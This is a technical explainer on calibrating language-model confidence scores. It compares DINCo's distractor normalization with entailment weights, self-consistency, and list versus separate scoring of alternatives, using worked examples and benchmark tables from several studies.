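With full access, the program runs beam search on the original question. Beam search keeps several partial answers, say ten. At each step it extends all of them by one token and keeps the ten most probable results. It ends with ten different answers, whereas independent sampling would mostly repeat the most common ones.

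Many commercial services don't offer beam search but do report the most likely tokens at each position. The program can keep the beginning of the main answer, replace the next token with another likely one, and have the model continue from there. When GPT-4.1 answered "17 years" to a question about how long a mufti of Tunisia had served, the alternatives this method produced included "Twenty years", "Two years" and "12 years".

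If the service returns only text, the program prompts the model for a list of guesses. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's comparison, distractors generated this way overlapped least with each other and with the main answer, probably because the model generates each guess with the earlier ones in its context.

A claim taken from a longer text, such as a biography, doesn't come with a question. The model is instead prompted to write a similar statement that is plausible but false, with examples such as changing Barack Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to Kenya. Beam search on this prompt gives several distractors.

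A distractor doesn't have to be false. When GPT-4.1 listed guesses for the question about the mufti, its main answer was 2 years, and the right answer, 3, was among the distractors. Asked about each number separately, it stated a confidence of 80% or 100% every time. These confidences summed to 9.56, so normalizing lowered the main answer's score from 1.00 to 0.10. The distractors served their purpose by revealing that the model would accept almost any number. They also need to be plausible only to the model under test, not to an expert, so Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest that a smaller, cheaper model could write them, though they did not try it.

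### Scoring and weighting

The program next reads a truth score for the main claim and each distractor, using a separate prompt for each. Some distractors restate others, and some are compatible with the main claim, so just adding the scores would be wrong. DINCo corrects for both problems with an entailment model, a small language model trained to compare two texts. It gives the probabilities that the first text entails the second (if the first is true, so is the second), contradicts it, or does neither.

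Each distractor d gets two weights. The uniqueness weight is

1 / (sum of P(d′ entails d) over all distractors d′, including d itself).

If three distractors all mean the same, each entails the others, so each gets a weight of 1/3. Together they count as one distractor with their average score. The contradiction weight, where m is the main claim, is

(P(m contradicts d) + P(d contradicts m)) / 2.

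It is near 1 for a true rival and near 0 for a distractor that could be true together with the main claim. The total is then

score(m) + sum over all distractors of (score × uniqueness weight × contradiction weight),

and the repaired score is score(m) divided by this total, or by one if the total is smaller.

DINCo's last step is to average the repaired score with self-consistency. The model answers the question several more times, with some randomness, and self-consistency is the proportion of answers that match the main one, counting the main answer itself. DINCo includes this measure because models often generate one answer and score another higher. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's suggestibility test, the most probable of Qwen3-8B's ten candidate answers also had the highest truth score on only 592 of the 1,000 questions.

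Suppose the main claim, that a museum opened in 1931, has a truth score of 0.8, and the entailment model outputs only probabilities of 0 or 1 for every comparison. The table gives invented scores for four distractors. The second rewords the first, and the fourth is compatible with the main claim.

| Distractor | Truth score | Uniqueness weight | Contradiction weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
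| It opened in 1934 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| It first opened its doors in 1934 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| It opened in 1928 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| It opened in spring | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

The weighted total is 0.8 + 0.95, or 1.75, and the repaired score is 0.8 / 1.75, or 0.46. Without weights, the total would be 3.0 and the score 0.27. If three of five further samples also give 1931, self-consistency is (3 + 1) / 6, or 0.67, and the average of 0.46 and 0.67 is 0.56.

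Wang and Stengel-Eskin report a case in which Qwen3-8B was asked what a character in *The Living Daylights* kept in her cello case. The model answered "A gun", with a truth score of 1.00, but it also gave at least 0.97 to a bomb, a stash of drugs, a jar of pickles, a jar of pickled gherkins and a secret weapon. The two jars each got a uniqueness weight of about one half, and the secret weapon, which could be a gun, got a contradiction weight of 0.10. Dividing by the weighted total over all ten answers, 5.91, reduced the score for "A gun" to 0.17. Dividing by the unweighted total would have reduced it to 0.13.

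### Why omitting the weights is worse than no repair

The weights hardly matter in that example, but over a whole dataset, whether the repair helps depends on them. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested Qwen3-8B with and without the weights on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a standard trivia dataset. The scores from this test don't include self-consistency.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
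| Raw truth score | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.817 |
| Normalized with weights | 0.171 | 0.190 | 0.853 |
| Normalized without weights | 0.358 | 0.335 | 0.778 |

Without the weights, normalization did worse on all three measures than leaving the scores unnormalized, probably because it most distorts the scores of answers the model is most confident in. For those answers, the model's most probable outputs are often the same answer in different words, and they all rightly get high scores. Suppose a model gives 0.98 to a correct answer, 0.95 to each of four rewordings and 0.02 to each of five wrong answers. The unweighted total is 4.88, so the correct answer's share is only 0.20. Weighting removes the rewordings from the total, because they don't contradict the main answer, and raises the share to 0.91.

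Now suppose the model is guessing and gives 0.9 to its main answer and 0.5 to each of nine real rivals. The main answer's share of the total is 0.17 with or without weights. Without weights, the known answer and the guess get almost the same score, which would explain why AUROC fell as well as calibration. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's data, distractors with high truth scores did tend, though only weakly, to repeat other distractors and to agree with the main answer.

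Averaging with self-consistency limits the damage. The full method's ECE was 0.097 with weights and 0.130 without.

Hedna and colleagues used no weights, and joint normalization still reduced the ECE of Llama 3.2-3B from 0.161 to 0.065. But three quarters of their questions were multiple-choice, and exam options rarely restate each other. When they replaced the last quarter of the 2,000 questions with an open-ended version, for which the model had to generate distractors, the ECE of the normalized score was 0.173. Overlapping distractors may be part of the reason, although the model also answered fewer of these questions correctly.

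The weights depend on the accuracy of the entailment model. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tried four entailment models with Qwen3-8B. The ECE of the normalized score ranged from 0.114 to 0.171, while that of the full method, which includes self-consistency, ranged from 0.088 to 0.108. In one example of a typical mistake, the main claim was that the actress Kalki Koechlin played a character called Nandini in the film *Chandni Chowk to China*. One distractor changed the film to "Chandni Chowk to Russia", and the entailment model gave it a contradiction weight of 1.00, though an actress could play a Nandini in both films. This distractor added 0.45 to a total of 1.48.

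The formulas also don't account for alternatives that overlap without either entailing the other. If the main claim is that someone was born in Paris in 1980, "born in Lyon" and "born in 1985" both contradict it, and neither entails the other, so both get full weight. But the person could have been born in Lyon in 1985, so even a coherent model's scores could add up to more than one. Splitting the claim into a birthplace and a birth year avoids the problem.

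DINCo did badly in one independent test. Hedna and colleagues found that with Gemma 2-2B, DINCo had an ECE of 0.408, against 0.256 for the model's stated confidence, and an accuracy of 32.7% instead of 51.6%. They blame the entailment weights. But the weights change only an answer's score, so they can't explain the loss of accuracy. DINCo also lowered accuracy on the other three models, which Hedna and colleagues attribute to using beam search to choose the main answer. It seems safer to let the model answer normally and use beam search only for the distractors.

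### How many distractors are enough

A distractor affects the result only through its weighted score, so a few high-scoring distractors are more useful than many low-scoring ones. Of the eight distractors for the claim about Koechlin, four scored 0.01 or less, including one that put the character in *Titanic*. If the model had generated only those four, the total would have been 0.50, and DINCo would have left the raw score of 0.49 unchanged, although the other distractors indicate that it should be about 0.33. Plain division by this total would have inflated the score further, to 0.98.

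Two of the stronger distractors in this example were identical except for stray asterisks in one. The model gave 0.07 to the clean version and 1.00 to the other. The uniqueness weights of one half averaged the two scores, which is a useful side effect, but removing such formatting before scoring would be better.

In their main tests, Wang and Stengel-Eskin used five distractors and five self-consistency samples. How they split the budget between the two made little difference as long as each got between a quarter and three quarters of it. Using only distractors or only samples gave worse calibration, and a larger budget did not make up for it.

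The number of distractors needed depends on the question. If only two teams played in a final, one is enough. For the question about the mufti, GPT-4.1 accepted nearly every number it had listed, so twenty guesses instead of ten would probably have halved the score again. A sensible rule is to add distractors until new ones barely change the weighted total, and to treat the score as an upper estimate if the total is still growing when generation has to stop.

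Five distractors and five samples took 32% more computation than ten self-consistency samples for Qwen3-8B. The entailment model makes k(k + 1) comparisons for k distractors, or 30 for five, but it is so small that these account for less than 1% of the computation. Most of the extra computation comes from scoring each distractor in a new prompt. Asking "is your answer correct?" immediately after the model has written a distractor reduces the extra computation to 10%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin describe this version's calibration as similar. Its ECE was similar, but its AUROC was lower for all four models they tested, by between 0.013 and 0.045.

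### Is there really one common factor?

DINCo divides every score by the same number, so it can't correct a bias that favors some alternatives over others, such as a bias toward famous answers. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.5 for an obscure right answer, 0.3 for a famous wrong one and 0.2 for another obscure one. If the bias multiplies the obscure answers by 1.2 and the famous one by 2.5, the raw scores are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.24. Dividing by their total gives 0.38, 0.47 and 0.15, so the famous wrong answer still ranks first, with a share well above its underlying probability of 0.3.

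Some evidence suggests that familiarity has this effect. *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) reports that the more frequent a statement was according to a language model, the less likely the model was to classify it as false. That classification is close to a truth score, though the analysis was exploratory.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured an answer's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. Among wrong answers about films, five of the six models were more confident in more popular names, with correlations of 0.19 to 0.31, while ChatGPT was slightly less confident in them. For birthplaces, popularity and confidence were almost unrelated. Confidence often correlated more strongly with the number of Wikipedia articles that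 mention both the answer and the subject of the question. For ChatGPT's wrong answers, this correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs. So the riskiest rival may be one closely associated with the subject, such as a film's producer when the question asks for its director. The study measured confidence as the probability of generating the answer, which may not behave like a truth score.

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, replace the common factor with a separate factor for each option that grows with the option's popularity. They built several versions of the same multiple-choice questions. In one, all three wrong options were more popular than the right answer, and in another, all three were less popular. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 58.7% on the first version to 67.3% on the second, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's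 rose from 55.4% to 64.6%. Popularity made no real difference to the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, which scored 45.5% on the first version and 44.9% on the second.

Abdallah and colleagues also report that, on questions that five models could answer without seeing options, the models chose a more popular option in 99.8% of their errors in the first version. This figure is much weaker evidence than it seems, because every wrong option in that version was more popular by design. The models also saw all the options together, whereas DINCo scores each one separately.

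One result suggests that normalization can work even when the wrong answers are common misconceptions. TruthfulQA's questions target such misconceptions, so its wrong options are often widely believed. When Hedna and colleagues normalized Llama 3.2-3B's scores over the supplied options, AUROC was 0.818 on TruthfulQA and between 0.59 and 0.65 on their three other datasets.

The assumption of a common factor is therefore most doubtful when the model has little other information and one alternative is much more familiar than the others or much more closely associated with the subject. Beam search may reduce the problem because its distractors are all answers the model was already likely to give, whereas a supplied list can mix familiar answers with obscure ones.

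The work of Zhu and Griffiths raises a more basic objection. They asked four models for the probabilities of events such as "A", "B but not A" and "A or B". The first two should add up to the third. If a bias multiplied all three by the same factor, they still would. But the models' answers tended to add up to more than the third, which fits a bias that adds something to every judgment. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that models, like people, mix the underlying probability P with a starting assumption of one half:

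score = w × P + (1 − w) / 2,

where w is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the model relies more on evidence. With w = 0.8, underlying probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 become scores of 0.66, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18. The leading score falls slightly, while the others nearly double. Dividing by the total of 1.20 gives the leader only 0.55, so the repair moves it further from 0.7.

Comparing a claim with its negation would not reveal such a bias. The leading claim scores 0.66 and its negation, which has a probability of 0.3, scores 0.34, so the two scores sum to exactly 1. If a model's scores for claims and their negations usually sum to about one but its totals over longer lists are too high, a pull toward one half explains the pattern better than a common factor does. Zhu and Griffiths tested older models, including GPT-4, and asked them to write down a number, so their formula may not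 describe the token probabilities of newer models.

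## Scoring the alternatives separately or in one list

The repairs described so far mostly use separate scoring, with one yes/no question per alternative. In list scoring, a single prompt contains all the alternatives, usually with a letter in front of each, and each alternative's score is the probability of its letter as the next token. Dividing each score by the combined probability of the letters makes the scores sum to one.

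Scoring the alternatives separately shows when the scores are incoherent. For example, Li and colleagues found for Jev that the separate scores for three labels added up to 1.14 on average. A list question about the same labels would return scores that sum to one whatever the model had computed. If a list gives two rivals 0.5 each, their separate scores could both be 0.9 or both be 0.1.

The guarantee applies only to probabilities that the program reads from tokens. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write, in a single answer, a likelihood for every option. When the likelihoods did not sum to one, the researchers divided each by the total, as joint normalization does for separate scores.

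### What each procedure does well

Scoring the alternatives in one list is easier for the model. As Kadavath and colleagues point out, it only has to weigh a few concrete options against each other, rather than judge whether each is correct on its own. The options also show how specific the answer should be, for example whether "Washington" is enough or a fuller description is needed.

One advantage of scoring each option separately is that its score can't depend on the other options or their order. When the options are in one list, their order can have a large effect on the model's answers. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, shuffled the options of questions about what a bank customer wanted. Shuffling changed 4.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers when there were two options and 17.0% when there were 20. Averaging over every rotation of the list, so that each option takes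 each position once, still left 10.3% of the 20-option answers dependent on the original order.

*Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared the procedures directly. Two older models each generated four answers to each of 817 questions from TruthfulQA, the dataset about common misconceptions. Each model then scored its own answers, and the program selected the highest-scoring one for each question. Both measures in the table cover only the selected answers.

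| Procedure | PaLM-2 accuracy | PaLM-2 AUROC | GPT-3 accuracy | GPT-3 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List scoring | 58.3% | 0.532 | 72.2% | 0.480 |
| Separate scoring | 59.1% | 0.738 | 67.8% | 0.485 |
| Separate scoring with the other answers in view | 59.0% | 0.688 | 68.5% | 0.514 |
| Choose from the list, then score the winner separately | 58.3% | 0.738 | 72.2% | 0.517 |

With PaLM-2, the two procedures chose answers about equally well, but the list scores were almost useless for telling which questions the model had got right. Ren and colleagues attribute this to list scores depending on which other answers are in the list, which vary from question to question. With GPT-3, list scoring chose better by more than four points, but no procedure's scores were much better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The last row uses the list to choose the answer and a separate question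 to score it. Its AUROC roughly matches that of the better procedure for both models. The separate scores here are raw, so the comparison doesn't test joint normalization.

### Showing the model its other answers

The third row of the table is a compromise that Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022. They had the model generate five answers to a question, showed it all five as "brainstormed ideas", and asked whether a particular one was true. On short-answer tasks such as trivia and arithmetic, this improved P(True) markedly compared with showing only that answer. The benefit was smaller on tasks with long answers, such as writing programs.

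Ren and colleagues found no such improvement with PaLM-2, whose AUROC fell from 0.738 to 0.688 when the prompt included the other answers. Duplicate answers may explain the difference. In Kadavath and colleagues' example, "Thomas Jefferson" appears twice among five suggestions for the third US president, so the list shows which answer the model generates most often. Ren and colleagues removed duplicates, so their lists lacked this information. The gain Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 may therefore have come partly from the same information that self-consistency uses.

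The model still gives each of the five suggestions a separate P(True), so the scores may not add up to one, and a program can still normalize them. But each score now depends on which other answers are in the prompt.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Independence of irrelevant alternatives, a rule from choice theory, requires that the ratio between the probabilities of two options stay the same whatever other options are on the list. Suppose a model that routes customers' messages gives 0.6 to "billing" and 0.3 to "shipping". Adding "careers" to the list may lower both numbers, but "billing" should stay twice as likely as "shipping".

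For exclusive options, the laws of probability imply that the ratio between two options' probabilities doesn't depend on what else is in the list. Feng treats a list answer as a probability conditional on the right answer being in the list, so the probability of A is P(A) / P(list) and that of B is P(B) / P(list). Dividing one by the other cancels P(list) and leaves P(A) / P(B).

Scoring each alternative separately and then dividing by the total always obeys the rule, because dividing two scores by the same total leaves their ratio unchanged. Scoring them in one list may not, because the model processes the whole list before it scores any option. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question about how important family is. With all the answers listed, the model gave 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". When "not at all important", which had received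 almost no probability, was removed, the figures became 75% and 15%, so the ratio between them fell from 12 to 5.

### The Jev option-set study

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested the rule on Jev in October 2026. They registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model, which cost less than seven dollars. For each question, Jev had to choose which of many labels fitted a short text. The labels described what a bank customer wanted, what a user of a general assistant wanted, or what a news story was about.

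For each text, the researchers asked Jev to choose between the right label and the wrong label it favoured most. They then added a third label and measured how much the odds between the first two changed. For this measurement they used only the 647 texts, about a quarter of the total, on which both labels had received at least 0.05, so the results describe cases where Jev was somewhat uncertain.

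They report shifts in nats, the unit of log-odds when the logarithm is natural. A shift of 1 nat multiplies or divides the odds by e, about 2.72. A shift of 0.20 nats changes the odds by a factor of 1.22, and one of 0.52 nats by a factor of 1.68. A shift of 0.3 nats moves a probability of 0.70 down to about 0.63 or up to about 0.76.

Jev's answers also vary between identical sets of calls, typically by 0.15 to 0.17 nats, so Rajput and colleagues asked everything at least twice and subtracted the variation between repeats. The table gives the remaining shifts for the two main datasets. The typical shift is a root mean square, which ignores direction. The average shift is positive if the odds moved toward the right label.

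| Added label | Typical shift (nats) | Average shift (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 |
| Random, from the same dataset | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 |
| Similar to the right label | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 |
| The wrong label in other words | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 |

Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, changed the odds between the other two. The first four kinds of label changed Jev's top choice on only 5% to 6% of all the banking texts, so the violation affects the probabilities more than the decision.

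Longer lists made the distortion worse. With unrelated labels as padding, the typical shift grew from 0.26 nats at four options to 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255. A shift of 1 nat can change a probability of 0.70 to 0.46 or 0.86. Padding from the same dataset produced a smaller shift, 0.80 nats at 255 options. Unrelated padding also lowered accuracy, from 0.853 with two options to 0.814 with 255.

Rajput and colleagues then asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each option. Adding options now shifted the ratio between two scores by no more than 0.02 nats, so separate scoring fixed the problem it was meant to fix. But the highest-scoring option was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's choice from the same list. With 128 options, separate scoring was correct 69.3% of the time and list scoring 84.9%. Ties explain little of the gap, because they occurred in only 3.9% of calls.

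Jev's list scores can still be well calibrated for a fixed list. In *General Decision Models* by Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), Jev had an ECE of 0.053 over nearly 11,000 questions, lower than that of any general-purpose chat model in the comparison. Problems arise when someone sets a threshold on one list and applies it to another.

### Two other models for comparison

Rajput and colleagues repeated parts of the study with two models they could run themselves. Kev-4B scores each option independently and then normalizes the scores. With Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an ordinary language model, they listed the options in the prompt and read the probability of each option's name. The accuracies are lower than those above because they are for texts on which Jev was in doubt.

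| | Jev, list scoring | Kev-4B, independent scores | Qwen3.5-4B-Base, list in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical shift from one added option (nats) | 0.20–0.52 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.70–1.10 |
| Accuracy with 2 options | 0.729 | 0.747 | 0.549 |
| Accuracy with 255 options, unrelated padding | 0.627 | 0.578 | 0.497 |
| Accuracy with 255 options, same-dataset padding | 0.678 | 0.592 | 0.510 |

Kev-4B satisfies the independence rule almost perfectly. It was slightly more accurate than Jev with two options but lost more accuracy than Jev as the list grew. It probably lost more because each added option is another chance for a wrong answer to score higher than the right one, and the model never compares the two side by side. Rajput and colleagues attribute the loss to independent scoring giving every wrong option its own share, but that can't be the whole reason, because dividing the scores by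 the total never changes which option comes first.

List scoring isn't always more accurate. In *Joint or Per-Option?*, Stekel (2026) trained small models (32 million parameters) to read the options either together or one at a time. Reading them one at a time scored 5.8 points higher on a scale that corrects for guessing, or 2.8 points higher when both versions had about the same training compute. The advantage appeared only when training started from a model that could already score a query paired with a single candidate. When the starting model lacked that experience, the two versions were indistinguishable. Jev's loss of 8.7 points may therefore be due more to its training than to separate scoring in general.

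The direction of the distortion also differs between models. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) reports a similar test on Laya, a small open model that reads all the options at once. Each doubling of the number of options raised the odds of the right answer over a fixed rival by 0.24 to 2.07 nats. With Jev, long lists of unrelated options lowered those odds, so no single correction could undo the effect for both models.

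If Laya followed the independence rule, its answers to two-option questions would determine its scores for the whole list. Khan and colleagues tried to reconstruct the full-list scores this way. The reconstruction's accuracy was within 4.7 points of the full list's, but its probabilities were off by 9 to 23 points. Their texts were synthetic, and another language model labeled them.

### Duplicates dilute the right answer

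The independence rule gives the wrong result when two options mean the same thing. Suppose a model scores a right answer 0.8 and a wrong answer 0.4 in separate questions, so their shares are 0.67 and 0.33. If someone adds a rewording of the wrong answer that also scores 0.4, the right answer's share falls to 0.5.

| Versions of the wrong answer | Total | Share of the right answer | Share of each wrong version |
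|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The right answer remains twice as likely as any single version of the wrong one, as the rule requires. But the copies add no new possibility, so the right answer should keep 0.67 and the copies should divide the remaining 0.33. With a threshold of 0.6, one reworded copy is enough to make a program reject a right answer it would otherwise accept.

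Choice theorists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. If a traveller is equally likely to go by car or by red bus, painting half the buses blue shouldn't reduce the chance of going by car from one half to one third. Feng therefore applies the independence rule only to options that exclude each other, and requires a near-duplicate to take its probability out of the original's share.

In Rajput and colleagues' study, Kev-4B came close to full dilution. Adding a reworded copy of a wrong label multiplied the odds of the right label against the two wrong versions combined by about 0.57, where full dilution would give 0.5. The copy affected Jev much less. The right label's average probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, while the independence rule predicts about 0.49. However, the copy got only about a third of the probability that the two wrong versions shared, rather than half, so it was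 a partial substitute for the original wrong label.

List scoring can therefore handle duplicates that separate scoring needs a correction for, such as the entailment weights in DINCo. But not every model does this as well as Jev. JevBench tests whether the combined probability of a claim and its near-duplicate stays within 0.05 of the probability the claim had alone. Models passed 67% of these tests on average, and some passed as few as 12.5%.

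### Do yes/no answers match the list?

If a model's list scores were its probabilities for the options, then its score for "yes" on "Is it this option?" should equal that option's share in the list. JevBench tests this with a four-option question followed by a yes/no question about each option. A test passes only if, for every option, the list score and the yes/no score are within 0.05 of each other.

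On average, the 21 models passed 7.9% of these tests, and the best passed 29.2%. The difference in format explains only part of this. When Feng posed a yes/no question as a choice between the options "yes" and "no", the answer changed by no more than 0.05 in 73% of tests. One version of JevAny-Qwen-4B passed every test of that kind, but its yes/no answers still often didn't match its list answers.

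Some mismatches can occur even when the model is consistent, because a list question forces it to choose among the options, while a yes/no question allows for an answer outside them. For example, separate scores of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 sum to 0.8, and dividing each by that sum gives the correct list scores of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. If this explains a mismatch, the separate scores should sum to no more than one and should match the list scores once divided by their sum. Feng found that 429 of the 464 failures broke at least one of these conditions by more than 0.05.

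Joint normalization therefore doesn't reliably produce the same numbers as a list question. The mismatch doesn't show which set of numbers is better, because the test doesn't compare either set with the right answers.

### Estimating a whole distribution

A study of a different task supports asking separate questions. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) used language models to fill in the probabilities in 80 published Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, each with a table of its probabilities under every combination of values of the variables that influence it. One entry might be the probability of lung cancer in a smoker.

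With separate prompts, the model reasoned about one possible value of a variable at a time and gave its probability, and the program then divided each probability by their sum. With a joint prompt, the model wrote the whole distribution in one answer, such as (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). Nafar and colleagues compared both with the published tables by KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Separate prompts had the lower median divergence for seven of the eight models, all except a DeepSeek model.

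They suggest two reasons: a model that writes several numbers in a row conditions each one on those before it, so an early mistake can distort the rest, and a single prompt about every value may be too complicated. The first reason doesn't apply to reading letter probabilities, which the model computes all at once, so the result supports separate prompts mainly when the model writes its numbers as text. Also, nearly all the variables had only two or three values. Joint prompts were still better than a uniform guess for most models, and they need only one call per distribution.

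### Which procedure for which purpose

List scoring is the natural first choice for picking one answer from a fixed list of distinct options, because it takes one call and lets the model compare the options. If their order is arbitrary, averaging over several orders is worth the extra calls. Small models trained to score one option at a time are an exception, and testing a given model on a few hundred questions with known answers will show whether it is one.

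Separate scoring is better for comparing scores across questions or across lists that change, but only if the scores are left raw. After joint normalization, each option's share depends on the whole list, because every new option adds to the total, though the ratio between two options still doesn't depend on the others. An engineer who applies a threshold to shares has to keep the list fixed or reset the threshold when the list changes.

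Only separate scoring can reveal incoherence, and it also suits alternatives that may be true together. When the model generates the distractors, separate scoring needs a safeguard against duplicates. For written probability estimates, Nafar and colleagues' results favour prompting for each estimate separately and then dividing each by their sum, if the extra model calls are practical.

Separate scoring and lists can also be combined. Ren and colleagues take the answer from a list, then measure the model's confidence in it with a separate question. Huang and colleagues' method, Runoff, first scores every option separately, then compares only the few leading candidates in lists where each candidate takes each position once. On Qwen3-8B, Runoff's average accuracy over five datasets was 65.8%, compared with 63.5% for a single list and 66.8% for averaging over all rotations. Shuffling the options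 changed none of Runoff's answers.

Runoff normalizes the odds of the separate scores instead of the scores themselves. Two options that score 0.9 and 0.8 have odds of 9 and 4, so their shares are 0.69 and 0.31, whereas dividing each score by their sum gives 0.53 and 0.47. Normalizing the odds is correct if the two scores are independent pieces of evidence and exactly one option is true. The chance that only the first is true is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the chance that only the second is true is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the first option's share is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69. But it also changes scores that are already coherent, turning 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.94 and 0.06. This is harmless if the shares are only used to select candidates, but they would be overconfident as probabilities.

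## How much normalization improves calibration and accuracy

The most direct test of joint normalization compares the same truth scores before and after normalization. DINCo's main results don't isolate this effect because the full method also averages in self-consistency, but Wang and Stengel-Eskin also report the normalized score on its own, which the table compares with raw P(True). SimpleQA contains short factual questions meant to challenge frontier models, and BioASQ contains questions of the kind biomedical experts ask. In the biography rows, the model scored single claims from biographies it had written.

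| Model | Material | ECE, raw | ECE, normalized | AUROC, raw | AUROC, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | TriviaQA | 0.387 | 0.084 | 0.720 | 0.806 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.189 | 0.168 | 0.826 | 0.845 |
| Gemma-3-4B | TriviaQA | 0.300 | 0.218 | 0.702 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.817 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3-32B | TriviaQA | 0.153 | 0.194 | 0.862 | 0.880 |
| Qwen3-32B | BioASQ | 0.255 | 0.107 | 0.801 | 0.828 |
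| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.644 | 0.729 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA | 0.409 | 0.105 | 0.617 | 0.662 |
| Qwen3-8B | Biographies | 0.433 | 0.191 | 0.625 | 0.681 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Biographies | 0.527 | 0.123 | 0.683 | 0.726 |

Normalization lowered ECE in nine of the ten comparisons, and the average across all ten fell from 0.344 to 0.153. The Brier score improved in the same nine. AUROC rose in all ten, by 0.018 to 0.089.

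The gains in AUROC are smaller but more informative. These models were mostly overconfident, so even multiplying every score by the same fraction can reduce ECE, but doing so leaves AUROC unchanged. AUROC rises only if normalization tends to lower the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones, so the totals must contain some information about which answers are wrong.

Normalization also breaks ties. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, a third of answer pairs had the same raw score, and so many answers shared the top score that even the strictest threshold that accepted any answers accepted about 24% of the wrong ones. With the full DINCo method, only 0.2% of pairs were tied. Self-consistency over six answers can take only six values, so nearly all of this reduction in ties must come from the normalized scores.

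Even after normalization, Qwen3-8B's scores for biography claims had a Brier score of 0.263, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. The probability with which the model generated its answer is an alternative that needs no extra calls. Normalized scores had a lower ECE than this generation probability in five of the eight short-answer comparisons and a higher AUROC in six. In the other two, which used the commercial models, the generation probability had the higher AUROC, at 0.800 against 0.729 for GPT-4.1 and 0.773 against 0.662 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, the generation probability works best for short answers with one standard wording and is of little use for longer text.

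### Stated percentages instead of token probabilities

When a service returns only text, DINCo has to use a percentage that the model writes for each answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this version on SimpleQA.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, raw P(True) | 0.547 | 0.549 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4.1, normalized percentages | 0.213 | 0.270 | 0.607 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, raw P(True) | 0.409 | 0.393 | 0.617 |
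| Gemini 2.5 Flash, normalized percentages | 0.208 | 0.262 | 0.595 |

Here AUROC fell for both models, and both Brier scores remained worse than the score from always predicting 0.5. But the rows differ in more than normalization, since the raw scores are token probabilities and the normalized scores were computed from percentages. The drop in AUROC may come from using percentages, which tend to be round numbers, rather than from normalization.

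Wang and Stengel-Eskin made a fairer comparison, using stated percentages both with and without normalization, for six combinations of smaller models and datasets. Normalization lowered ECE in all six and raised AUROC in five. The exception was Qwen3-8B on biographies, where AUROC fell from 0.749 to 0.693. So normalizing stated percentages usually helps, but less reliably than normalizing token probabilities.

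### Results from a second group

Hedna and colleagues also tested joint normalization, but without DINCo's overlap weights. ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.065 for Llama 3.2-3B, from 0.369 to 0.141 for Gemma 2-2B, and from 0.248 to 0.154 for Phi 3.5-Mini. For the Llama model, normalization raised AUROC only from 0.673 to 0.694. Using P(True) instead of the confidence the model stated with its answer had raised AUROC much more, from 0.510 to 0.673.

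Part of the improvement in ECE may come from dividing the probability of the token "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False", which requires no alternative claims. Hedna and colleagues define P(True) without this division. Srey and colleagues measured the effect of the division alone, within a single question. On their multilingual true-or-false statements, it lowered ECE from 0.339 to 0.206 and raised AUROC from 0.591 to 0.694. When the baseline is the undivided probability of "True", the measured gain from joint normalization can therefore include the gain from this division. The DINCo comparisons avoid this problem because their raw scores already include the division.

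The effect varied between datasets. The next table gives the ECE of the stated confidence, followed by that of the normalized score.

| Dataset | Llama 3.2-3B | Gemma 2-2B | Phi 3.5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 0.218 → 0.133 | 0.549 → 0.395 | 0.290 → 0.261 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.106 → 0.091 | 0.194 → 0.163 | 0.264 → 0.171 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.095 → 0.117 | 0.082 → 0.185 | 0.109 → 0.129 |
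| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.372 → 0.089 | 0.267 → 0.104 | 0.343 → 0.146 |

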